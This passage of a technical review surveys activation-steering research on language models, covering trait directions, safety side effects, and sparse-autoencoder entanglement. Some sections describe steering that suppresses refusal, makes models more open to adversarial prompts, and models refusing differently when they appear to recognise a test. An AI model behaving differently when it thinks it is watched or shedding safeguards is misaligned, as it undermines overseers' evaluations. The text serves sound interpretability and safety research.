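Another approach trains the directions one after another, so that each takes account of the shifts from earlier steering. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that Big Five probes trained this way were nearly perpendicular and allowed independent control of several traits, while probes trained separately were correlated. Sequential training may work better because each direction can adapt to the changed activations, which a rotation alone can't do, but the method still needs testing on larger models.

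### Does steering stay on target, or are the traits dependent?

These results support both readings, partly because the experiments tested different changes in behaviour. Feng and colleagues started from the model's normal behaviour and pushed it in one direction, while Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim compared two extremes, at least one of which was usually far from normal. "On target" is also a weaker claim than "independent". A side effect of 18% is compatible with useful control of nervousness but still means that nervousness and carelessness are causally entangled. The two sides also used different models, traits and scales, so we can't treat 18% and 100% as competing estimates of the same quantity.

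A trait can also appear independent because it has no room to change. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 traits. They called the result destructive if both traits scored more than 20 points lower, out of 100, than when each was steered alone. This happened in some pairs of traits that the model rarely shows by default, but never in a pair that included a trait it already shows strongly.

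When a trait is already strong without its vector, interference with that vector matters less, so the trait's stability is little evidence about whether its direction overlaps with others. Pairs of vectors that weaken each other's traits are also hard to interpret, because two vectors at full strength usually disturb the activations more than one does. This could weaken both traits even if their directions don't overlap.

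### Is the direction for two traits the sum of their directions?

If traits combined independently, the direction for a pair of traits should be close to a weighted sum of the two individual directions. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, using eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. The theory has little scientific support, and they used it only as a set of labels.

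Zai and colleagues had three models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire about each tendency. They computed the direction for each tendency by subtracting the average activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest. For a pair of tendencies, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and computed a joint direction in the same way. They then fitted the joint direction with a weighted sum of the two single directions and measured what was left over.

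In Llama-3.1-8B, the part of the joint direction left over after fitting had an average length of 0.38, where the whole direction had a length of 1. Fitting the joint direction with two unrelated tendencies instead left 0.77, compared with 1.00 for random vectors. A leftover of 0.77 means that about 41% of the squared length lay in the plane of the two unrelated directions. Zai and colleagues take this as evidence that all the tendencies share a component.

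The characters themselves could produce the same result. Aladdin, for example, scored high on most of the eight tendencies. If characters like him are in the top ten for several tendencies, the directions for those tendencies will overlap even if the model represents the tendencies separately. This also makes the leftover of 0.38 look better than it should, because the characters with the highest sum of two scores are often among the highest on each score.

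Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test with moral dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The plane of the two relevant foundations accounted for only 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. For the Jungian tendencies in Llama, the figure was about 86%. The dilemmas were separate texts in a more narrative style, so they shared no characters or sentences with the texts for the single foundations. How closely such directions add up probably depends a lot on the choice of texts.

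### A pleasant–unpleasant axis

Emotion directions share a component in a different way. They lie along one axis, but some point one way and others the opposite way. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote a short story for each of nine emotions and had a language model produce 50 paraphrases of each. They averaged the activations for each emotion and found the direction along which the nine averages varied most. They call this direction a valence axis, valence being how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is.

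Any nine points have a direction of greatest variation, so finding one does not by itself show that they share a meaningful component. But the direction found in Qwen3-4B also distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones, although it was computed without any reviews. Its AUROC was 0.832, close to the 0.837 of logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. A model fitted to brain recordings from 123 people also predicted where 28 emotional videos would lie along this direction, with a correlation of 0.80.

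The axis was clearer in some models than in others. Radwan and colleagues tested 14 models and found that the axis correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of valence in seven of them. They could not detect the axis in three older, small models. Axes from different sizes of Qwen3 were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.995, but the average correlation between model families was only 0.585.

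Sentiment could also be readable from directions other than this axis, as gender is in BERT. The good result on film reviews does not rule this out. One could test for it by erasing the axis and training a new probe on what remains.

The method centres the nine averages before finding the valence axis, which keeps only the differences between the emotions. The axis is therefore not a common component like m in the moral example. Joy and sadness can both lie along it but point in opposite directions, which gives them a negative cosine.

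The Big Five directions have a similar layout. Neuroticism has a negative cosine with each of the other four traits. If we reverse it to point towards emotional stability, all ten cosines published by Bhandari, Fay and colleagues are positive, with a mean of 0.39. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability are all broadly desirable, so the common axis may reflect approval more than any particular trait. This would also explain why neuroticism was so often the largest side effect in the steering experiments.

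*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering one emotion also shifts others, in a pattern predictable from their arrangement in the model. Geometry may predict side effects better among closely related concepts than across a mixed list of behaviours like the one Ong and colleagues tested, where cosine similarity predicted them poorly.

### When does overlap reflect a real relation?

Some overlap follows from what the words mean. Nervous and calm are opposites, so their directions should point opposite ways. Calm and dependable are not synonyms, so a cosine of 0.75 between their directions needs another explanation. The model may have learned a real correlation between these traits in people, or a stereotype from its training text. The overlap could also be an artifact of the experiment, caused by similar baseline answers or the choice of characters.

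Balanced texts can help separate these cases. One could collect equal numbers of answers that are nervous and careful, nervous and careless, calm and careful, and calm and careless. If the cosine between the directions for nervousness and carelessness stayed near 0.60, the model probably does represent the two traits along overlapping directions. If it fell to near zero, the original prompts would more likely be the cause of the overlap.

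Side effects of steering need a similar check, because one answer can express several traits. A curious, talkative reply deserves high scores for both openness and extraversion, whichever steering vector produced it. Other side effects are less inevitable. When Bhandari, Fay and colleagues steered Llama away from conscientiousness and asked how it would approach an essay, its reply suggested copying from a book and then became panicked ("I'll probably fail!"). A judge would reasonably rate this as neurotic, but a reply can be careless without being anxious.

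One way to test whether two traits are necessarily linked is to check whether the model can produce them separately. When Feng and colleagues added the "outgoing" vector and subtracted the "compassionate" one in Qwen, extraversion stayed high while agreeableness fell. Qwen can therefore produce these two traits separately, so any side effect between them would be a failure of the steering vector and not a necessary link between the concepts.

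Valence might also explain some of the overlap among the moral foundations, since violations of all six are unpleasant. Erasing the valence axis from the activations and retraining the moral probes would test this. If the probes' mean cosine fell from 0.26 towards the 0.013 of the matched non-moral set, the common component would be mostly emotional. If it barely changed, a specifically moral component would be much more plausible.

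## Does steering one safety-related behaviour change others?

Steering a model to invent fewer facts or show less bias could also weaken its refusals or moral judgement, and a test of the intended behaviour alone would miss that harm. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) looked for such side effects using 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. Social behaviours and moral judgement changed most, while scores on reasoning tests barely changed.

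### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

The nine aspects are refusal of harmful requests, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Social behaviours include sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and attempts to keep the user talking. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and whether the model distorts an opinion that a user asks it to rephrase. Normative judgement covers commonsense morality and political views.

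Siu and colleagues steered three fairly small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, towards five goals. Four were to reduce each kind of hallucination and each kind of bias. The fifth was to suppress refusal, which tests how robust a model's safety training is. They did not steer towards refusal because that tends to make a model refuse everything. Three of the five steering methods use a difference of means, and two use a direction of greatest variation. In the standard setting, they rejected any steering that changed too much the model's predictions on ordinary instructions.

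Their entanglement score is the root mean square change on all the datasets outside the steered aspect:

E = √[ (1/n) × Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² ].

Here n is the number of those datasets, and yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the model's scores on dataset i before and after steering. If the scores on four untargeted datasets change by −12, −4, +3 and 0 percentage points, the average squared change is (144 + 16 + 9 + 0)/4 = 42.25, and the entanglement score is √42.25 = 6.5 points. The plain average of the changes is only −3.25 points, because the gain partly cancels the losses.

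Because the changes are squared, large ones make up most of the score. In this example, the 12-point fall contributes 85% of the total. Harm also raises the score just as an improvement of the same size does, and random changes add to it instead of cancelling out.

### Which behaviours changed

The table gives the entanglement scores in percentage points, combined over the methods and the three models. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harmful, so the last column covers only commonsense morality.

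| Steered | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviours | Reasoning | Epistemic integrity | Normative judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 3.2 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Hallucination | 0.8 | – | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Bias | 0.7 | 2.2 | – | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Suppressing refusal had the largest side effects, though not in every model. It made explicit bias and commonsense morality much worse in Llama but hardly changed them in Qwen.

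Suppressing refusal may directly cause some of the effect on social behaviours. If a user asks a chatbot to be a friend, replying that it is only a program is a mild refusal. The benchmark counts a false claim of friendship as an attempt to retain the user, so suppressing refusal could worsen this score even if the model represented refusal and friendliness separately.

The low figures for reasoning are partly due to the tests, which required single-token answers to multiple-choice questions and so did not cover reasoning that takes several steps. In an additional test with long documents, no steering changed the score by more than 6.1 points, but Llama scored only 26.1% before steering. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so steering had little room to lower its score. The social datasets are also smaller, so one changed answer moves a social score by about 0.9 points, compared with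 about 0.2 for a reasoning score. This makes the social scores noisier, but not by enough to explain a figure of 12.9.

The rows of the table are hard to compare because steering did not work equally well for each goal. Siu and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that steering closed. Steering against bias never closed more than 20% of the gap, so its side effects may be small only because it did little. For refusal, only two of the five methods had much effect, but the figure of 12.9 includes all five. The two that worked probably had larger side effects.

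Dividing each method's steering success by its entanglement score gives a fairer comparison. The two methods that suppressed refusal had ratios between 4.6 and 9.7, while no method for reducing hallucination had a ratio above 1.8. Steering against hallucination therefore had the worst side effects relative to its intended effect.

### Were the side effects mostly harmful?

Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total squared change, so large changes count for more. In the example with four datasets, the two falls would make up 160/169, or 95%, although they were only two of the three changes. Siu and colleagues counted 990 changes, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes were therefore only moderately more common than beneficial ones, but they were much larger.

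High starting scores could explain some of this difference, since a score of 95% can fall much further than it can rise. The one clear exception was epistemic integrity when refusal was the target. Only 30% of its squared change was harmful, so its scores improved more than they worsened.

When steering reduced hallucinations that contradict the supplied text, Gemma's political views shifted to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the benchmark, hallucination steering produced political shifts ranging from 28% left to 25% right. If relying more closely on a text naturally changed a model's political views, the two models should have shifted in the same direction.

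These shifts may not reflect what the models would write. In the standard setting, Llama gave no valid answer to 67% of the political questions, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers instead. A change in the more probable answer is weaker evidence than a change in the opinions a model writes.

Side effects also varied between methods with the same goal. Two methods reduced unsupported factual claims in Llama by similar amounts, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text and the other increased them. In another experiment, steering Llama towards better moral judgement made its answers more biased.

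Steering only on prompts that resemble the target kind reduced many of the side effects but did not remove them. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for the method to detect when to intervene.

Siu and colleagues describe these effects but do not explain their mechanism. They suggest superposition as a hypothesis and note that testing it would require finding the features that share a direction and showing that the steering vector acts on them.

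Ong and colleagues came closer to an explanation by tracing what steering does in later layers. They used ordinary text to learn how a change at the steered layer carries over to a layer four or five further on, then used linear probes to estimate how the resulting change would affect each behaviour. In 68 to 78% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease, without steering the model. This supports the earlier point that a steering vector's effect depends on how later layers process it.

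Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on the affected behaviour, whichever behaviour they steered. Similarly, social behaviours and normative judgement have the two highest figures in every row of the SteeringSafety table. In Ong and colleagues' tests, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect, so general disturbance of the model is not the main cause.

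One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects of steering. At one end, answers became longer, showed more initiative and explained more, and at the other they became terse. Many apparently separate side effects may therefore be the same change in style. But removing this pattern left about half of the significant effects largely unchanged. The safety-related behaviours were also arranged differently in the two model families.

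### Can harmless steering weaken refusal?

In the SteeringSafety table, steering against bias or hallucination barely changed refusal, with scores of 0.7 and 0.8. This is reassuring for developers who steer for harmless reasons, but the test used plainly harmful requests, which the unsteered models answered less than 5% of the time. Steering might have weakened the models' tendency to refuse while leaving it strong enough for them to reject such obvious requests.

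Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested harder cases. They steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then asked three questions about side effects:

- Does the model keep its fluency and general knowledge?
- Does it still refuse requests that really are harmful?
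- Does it still refuse them when the prompt is designed to get around its safety training?

All five steering methods reduced over-refusal and largely passed the first two tests, but they failed the third because the models became substantially more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This happened even when the steering was designed to preserve justified refusals. One method made the steering direction perpendicular to the direction for justified refusal, but the models still became more vulnerable, so perpendicular directions did not guarantee separate effects here, as with personality traits.

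Goyal and Daumé saw the same thing when they steered models to rely more on a supplied text and less on their training. The models could still answer questions without a text, but irrelevant or misleading texts distracted them more easily. This side effect is close to the intended one, since a model that relies more on the supplied text will also rely more on a bad one. The increased vulnerability to adversarial prompts is harder to explain this way, because a model can in principle help with a prop knife and still refuse a disguised request for a real weapon.

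Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors for other traits can overlap with a model's refusal direction and change how often the model refuses. Ong and colleagues, however, found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. The two studies used different prompts and traits, and mostly different models, so overlap may predict side effects in some settings and not in others. A low cosine similarity is therefore not enough to show that a steering vector is safe.

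### Does a model refuse because it thinks it is being tested?

Before answering a request, some reasoning models write that it may be a test. If recognizing a test makes a model refuse more often, safety tests will overstate how often it refuses real users. Researchers have steered this recognition, called evaluation awareness, and measured whether refusal changes. When both change, refusal may depend on evaluation awareness, or the steering vector may act on refusal directly.

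This is a problem of mediation, which means working out whether one variable affects another through a third. In a simple linear model, the change in refusal is

ΔR = b·ΔE + c.

Here ΔE is the change in evaluation awareness, b is the effect of awareness on refusal, and c is the direct effect of steering on refusal. If refusal falls by 10 percentage points, awareness could account for 9 of them and the direct effect for 1, or the other way round. Measuring ΔR and ΔE in one steering experiment can't distinguish these cases, because b and c are both unknown.

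In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, using individual neurons instead of a single steering vector. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity. The researchers found neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. Changing the activity of these neurons made the model mention tests less often, but also made it refuse less often.

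A neuron can link two concepts even if their directions are perpendicular. Let e be the direction for evaluation awareness and r the direction for refusal, both of length 1, and suppose that a neuron adds

w = 0.8e + 0.6r.

If the neuron becomes inactive, the awareness score falls by 0.8 and the refusal score by 0.6. The cosine between the awareness direction e and the refusal direction r is zero, so comparing them would not reveal this link. To change awareness without affecting refusal, one would have to remove 0.8e and leave 0.6r in place.

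Feng and colleagues used this idea to separate the possible causes. They compared the refusal rate without any intervention (A), with the intervention (B), and with a version that left the refusal component in place (C). The total fall can be written as

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

The second term, C − B, is the part caused by the neurons' refusal component. The first term, A − C, was split by whether the model had mentioned a test in its original response.

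The statements about being tested explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusal, and the uncertainty intervals included zero. The refusal component explained about half (48 to 57%). The remaining 39 to 47% came from responses that had never mentioned a test. Unstated awareness of being tested could explain this part, but so could other internal changes.

A second comparison also suggests that the written statements were not the main cause. Feng and colleagues selected questions for which the model did not mention a test with or without the intervention. Refusal still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, while intervening on random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

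Although the statements explain only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusal, they may still have a large effect in the responses that contain them. Suppose that 15% of responses mention a test, and that removing the statement lowers refusal among them by 10 percentage points. This lowers the overall refusal rate by only 1.5 points, which is 10% of a total fall of 15 points.

Recognizing a test may still contribute to refusal despite this result. If these neurons respond to signs of a test and push the model towards refusal, the test is still a cause of the refusal, even though the effect doesn't pass through the written statement. The estimate for the refusal component also depends on how the refusal direction is defined. The estimate was 35% in one setting and 55% in another when the direction came from a single layer. This analysis covered only one model.

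### What counts as evaluation awareness?

The mediation question would be easier to answer if there were one good measure of awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what could be read from six models' activations with what the models wrote. They found a direction using 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the direction separated chat messages from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Some of that separation could come from the messages' format, as in Devbunova's experiment with rewritten chat messages.

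The same score barely predicted which responses would mention a test. Its rank correlation with a judge's rating of the response never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions did better. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, which limits how high the correlation could be. If 5% of responses mention a test, even a score that ranks all of them above the rest has a rank correlation of only about 0.38. The evidence for a gap between internal and stated awareness is therefore weaker than the low correlation suggests.

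The direction predicted the statements poorly, but steering along it could produce them. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the evaluation side, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Steering along other directions can have a similar effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

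Stated awareness of being tested also comes in different kinds. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful prompts that often made it mention a test. It refused 79.8% of the time when it described the user as testing its safety, 42.6% when it described the user as testing its abilities, and 34.7% when it did not mention a test.

Some prompts may lead the model to both a particular interpretation and a refusal, so these figures alone don't show that the interpretation caused the refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore changed how the test was described in the model's reasoning. In their clearest comparison, the refusal rate differed by 21.9 percentage points between the two interpretations. The direction of this effect is less certain than its size, because the individual changes have one sign in their results section and the opposite sign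 in their abstract and discussion.

Steering towards evaluation awareness also changed the mix of interpretations. Among responses that mentioned a test, the share concerned only with safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, and the share concerned only with abilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%. Refusal can therefore change even if the total rate of awareness stays the same, which a single variable E can't represent. Suppose that 20% of responses mention a test and all of them switch from safety to abilities. If the 37.2-point difference in refusal rates is causal, overall refusal falls by 0.20 × 37.2 = 7.4 percentage points.

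### Harmfulness and refusal can separate

The neurons in QwQ-32B connect refusal with evaluation awareness, but refusal is more obviously related to harmfulness, since recognizing that a request is harmful should be what makes a model refuse. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that how closely the harmfulness and refusal directions align depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions was highest around layer 12 of 32, and they were nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The same general pattern appeared in five model families.

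Chua and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions as differences of means between the same harmful and harmless prompts. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction from the tokens that follow it, just before the model replies. The labels alone can't separate the two concepts, because a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones. This is similar to the perfect aliasing in Jayabahu's game. The low cosine between the directions in late layers could reflect different concepts or the different token positions.

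They therefore computed two more directions from the model's responses. The harmfulness direction was the average activation of harmful responses minus that of harmless ones. The refusal direction was the average activation of refusals minus that of harmful responses. At layer 27, each new direction resembled its counterpart from the prompt, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, all four directions overlapped heavily.

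The agreement between prompt and response is good evidence that position alone does not explain the separation. The near-zero cosine within the responses is harder to interpret because the average for harmful responses appears in both directions, with opposite signs. This shared average creates overlap on its own, as a shared neutral baseline would. If the three averages were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine would be −0.5 rather than zero.

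Chua and colleagues found better evidence that the two scores measure different things. Some harmful prompts scored high for harmfulness and low for refusal, and others showed the reverse pattern.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusals based on safety and refusals based on what the model knows. Adding either direction generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered, and the choice of direction affected the reasons they gave. In a Llama model, each direction greatly increased refusals of both safety-related and knowledge-related prompts.

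*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model represents sycophantic agreement and factually appropriate agreement in different regions of activation space, but that the usual steering direction projects equally onto both. Reducing sycophancy along this direction could therefore also make the model disagree with users who are right.

More overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions may be desirable. Chua and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B so that harmful prompts would activate both directions. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and wrongful refusals on one test of harmless prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts reduced the attack success rate to 15.7% but raised wrongful refusals to 23.9%. Chua and colleagues' method also penalized changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts, so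 the lower rate of wrongful refusals may be due more to this penalty than to the link between the two directions.

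## If features look separate, can they be controlled separately?

Steering might avoid side effects if it used only features that each track a single concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding such features, because each SAE feature tends to be active for only a few kinds of text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences whose concepts they controlled. Standard scores suggested that the features were well separated, but steering one feature often changed several concepts.

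### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The grammar sets four concepts in each sentence:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. By default the values combine at random, so knowing a sentence's domain doesn't help predict its sentiment. Concepts in ordinary text are often correlated, so the researchers also trained SAEs on data with extra positive science sentences, which gave these two values a correlation from 0.1 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation.

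They studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared four types of SAE:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative feature values to zero and keeps the rest.
- A Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, in this case 128.
- SpADE activates features according to the activation's distance from learned points, so it can represent concepts that no flat boundary separates.
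- A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the difference between two sentences' activations. In theory, this lets it recover concepts even if they are correlated in the training data.

The first three used activations from the middle layer, and the SSAE used the last layer. For comparison, the researchers tested linear probes and public SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text.

### Does each feature track one concept?

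The mean correlation coefficient measures how well single features match single concepts. For each concept value, such as "past" or "science", Mueller and colleagues found the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly in the training data. They then measured that correlation on the test sentences and averaged the results. A score of 1 would mean that every concept value had its own perfectly correlated feature.

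No SAE came close to 1. Probes, which learn from labels, did much better until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. The SSAE's score was lower but hardly changed even when positive sentiment and science were completely correlated in training.

A low score could mean that features mix concepts or that each concept is split among several features. To distinguish these cases, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features, and recorded how much each feature contributed. A feature's disentanglement score is 1 if it helps predict only one concept, and 0 if it contributes equally to predicting all of them. The score is calculated as 1 minus the entropy of the feature's contributions, scaled so that an even spread has an entropy of 1. If 90% of a feature's contribution went to one of four concepts and 10% to another, its score would be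 0.77. Completeness applies the same formula to each concept, and is 1 if only one feature contributes to predicting it.

All the SAEs had high disentanglement and fairly low completeness. Most features therefore seemed to track one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Classifiers given a limited number of features generally improved little beyond about ten, but those using the ReLU SAE were still improving at 50.

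High disentanglement is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that the score can be misleading when there are more features than concepts. A small example shows how mixed features can get a perfect score. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, and that two of the features are

f₁ = A + 0.5B and f₂ = B + 0.5A.

A classifier can predict A perfectly by checking whether f₁ is above 0.75, and B by checking whether f₂ is above 0.75. Since the classifier doesn't need f₁ to predict B, f₁ gets a disentanglement score of 1, even though f₁ rises by 0.5 whenever B appears. The more features there are, the easier it is to find one that is sufficient for each concept.

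### What happened when the features were steered

For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues set the most strongly correlated feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used linear probes in the last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). They also added back the part of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result.

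Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of value j when steering the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of concept value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|.

Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target with its effects on other concepts. Independence compares how strongly a concept's own feature affects it with how strongly other concepts' features do. Both measures exclude other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative.

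Suppose steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and changes the log-odds of the seven voice, tense and sentiment values by a total of 8. Its selectivity is then 2/8 = 0.25, which was the mean selectivity for the ReLU SAE in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the mean scores, with the best single score in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
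|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.76 (1.25) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.72 (1.21) |

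Even the best mean selectivity was only 0.84, which implies side effects that add up to about 1.2 times the intended effect. A few individual features did better, and the most selective scored 1.29, so its side effects added up to 78% of its intended effect.

Steering one feature raised its target concept but also changed other concepts. Mueller and colleagues had thought that, because each concept was spread over many features, steering one feature might barely change its target, but they expected it to leave other concepts alone.

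The correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity, which was higher at 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons and lower in the other two. In Klein's probe experiments, by contrast, a 90% correlation in the training texts caused most of the systematic mixing. The generated text suggests that complete correlation may still matter. When the researchers steered Gemma's science feature, a story beginning "Once upon a time" went on to describe a girl with a genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on completely correlated data, the girl was also "brave".

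One reason features can look separate but not steer separately is that each feature has two vectors. The correlational scores test only the vector that detects the feature, while steering adds the other one. In the earlier example, r = (1, −0.75) measures concept A exactly and s = (0, 1.25) measures B. A feature that detects A with r would look perfectly separate. But if its steering vector were (1, 0.4), each unit of steering would raise the score for A by only 0.7 and would also raise the score for B by 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5.

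### Why the side effects add up

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interact when steered together. They call two features disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2.0, and steering the positive-sentiment feature raises them by 0.8. If steering both raises them by 2.8, the features are disjoint. If the increase is 3.5, they interact, and the interaction contributes the extra 0.7.

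In the first case, the features are disjoint, but the sentiment feature still changes the domain, so it isn't selective. Disjointness makes this side effect predictable but doesn't prevent it.

The researchers steered pairs of features at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times their maximum values, and compared the resulting changes in science and positive sentiment with the sums of the features' individual effects. The R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE type, model and training correlation tested. They conclude that features can act on separate subspaces without being selective.

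The result is good evidence that the effects add up, but weaker evidence for separate subspaces. For small changes to the activation, the change in a concept's log-odds is approximately g · u, where u is the added vector and g is the gradient, which describes how sensitive the log-odds are to each part of the activation. Adding a second vector v gives

g · (u + v) = g · u + g · v.

The effects add up whatever the angle between u and v. Even two copies of the same feature would pass the test, because pushing twice as far would have twice the effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses the same approximation to describe how steering one feature changes features in later layers.

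For the SSAE, additivity follows from the design of the experiment. Steering and measurement both happen in the last layer, and a linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is always the sum of its responses to each. For the other SAEs, the effect of steering passes through the second half of the model, which is not linear. Their near-perfect R² shows that this half responded almost additively, even to strong steering.

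Additivity could make it possible to steer one concept without changing another. Suppose that one unit of the science feature raises science by 2 and positivity by 1, while one unit of the sentiment feature raises science by 0.5 and positivity by 2. Adding 1.14 units of the science feature and subtracting 0.57 units of the sentiment feature would raise science by about 2 and leave positivity unchanged. This works only if each effect is also proportional to the steering strength, which additivity between features does not guarantee.

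### Could the test exaggerate the side effects?

Selectivity divides the change in the target by the sum of the changes in the other concept values, which number seven to nine depending on the target. If steering changed every value equally, selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14. At 0.25, the other changes add up to four times the target's, but the target still changes about twice as much as the average other value. At 0.84, it changes six to eight times as much. The sum also counts some changes twice. A shift from present to past tense, for example, adds two terms because it raises the log-odds of past tense and lowers those of present tense.

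The ReLU SAEs had the lowest scores overall, but they were barely sparse. Only about half of their features were inactive for a typical activation, compared with more than 99% in the public SAEs. Their scores may therefore be weak evidence about the SAEs that researchers normally use. The SSAEs were much sparser, with over 90% of features inactive, but their mean selectivity was still only 0.29 to 0.50.

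The probes could cause some of the apparent side effects. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, and they take this as evidence that the probes did not cause the entanglement. But a probe whose score depends on both concepts can pass this check. With a threshold of 0.8, the earlier score T + 0.6N always classifies the target T correctly. If T and the nuisance N are independent, the same classifications match N only half the time. Steering could still change this score by changing N alone.

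Setting a feature to five times its maximum also takes the activation outside the range of the probes' training data, where their scores may be unreliable. A stronger test would be to generate text from the steered model and have independent judges rate it for all four concepts.

The data are also narrow, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. The sentences come from a limited set of templates and vary in only four concepts. Both models are small. These conditions should make separation easier, so failures here are informative, but the exact scores may not apply to larger models or ordinary text.

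The size of the side effects is therefore uncertain. The broader finding that correlational scores do not guarantee selective steering is better supported, because steering also had side effects on the safety benchmarks in the previous section, and most of those scored the models' answers rather than using probes.

### Features that detect and features that control

A feature can detect a concept in the input very well but have little influence on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They estimated which 20 tokens each feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. For the input score, they took the tokens that most strongly activate the feature and calculated what share of them are among these 20. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral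 prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the 20 tokens rose in rank and probability when they steered the feature.

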